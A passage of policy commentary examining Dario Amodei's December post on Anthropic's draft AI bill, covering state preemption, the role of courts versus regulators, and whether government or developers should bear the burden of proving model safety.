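Amodei conceded more in his December post. He said Anthropic should not have circulated something that looked like a complete bill, and that the section overriding state laws was too broad. He had not read the text because he regarded it as a quick attempt to put the June framework into legal language. He promised that Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build more powerful AI. He wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

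He still defended the use of courts, arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because it never has to justify its decisions, while one that must convince a judge will work more rigorously. He acknowledged that this could look like a defence of Anthropic's interests. He gave no example of an agency that had become lax for this reason, and American drug regulation is an obvious counterexample, since the regulator can withhold approval without going to court and few companies find it lax.

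The effect of a rule depends heavily on whether the government must prove danger or the developer must prove safety. Suppose evaluators see a 30% chance that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the government had to prove imminent danger in court, it would probably lose, and the developer could release the model. If the developer had to prove the model was safe before releasing it, it could not release it. In 2023 Amodei had asked for something close to requiring developers to prove safety, but Anthropic's draft required the government to prove imminent danger.

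A company trying to forestall stronger rules would probably offer a weak draft while a stronger bill was already before Congress. That motive doesn't explain why Anthropic published a stricter framework four months earlier, when no other large developer was asking for as much. Anthropic may also have had a particular reason to want judges involved because, according to Mowshowitz, the government had already blocked its model Fable 5 without a formal procedure. That experience could lead a company to ask for legal protection whether it was sincere or self-interested.
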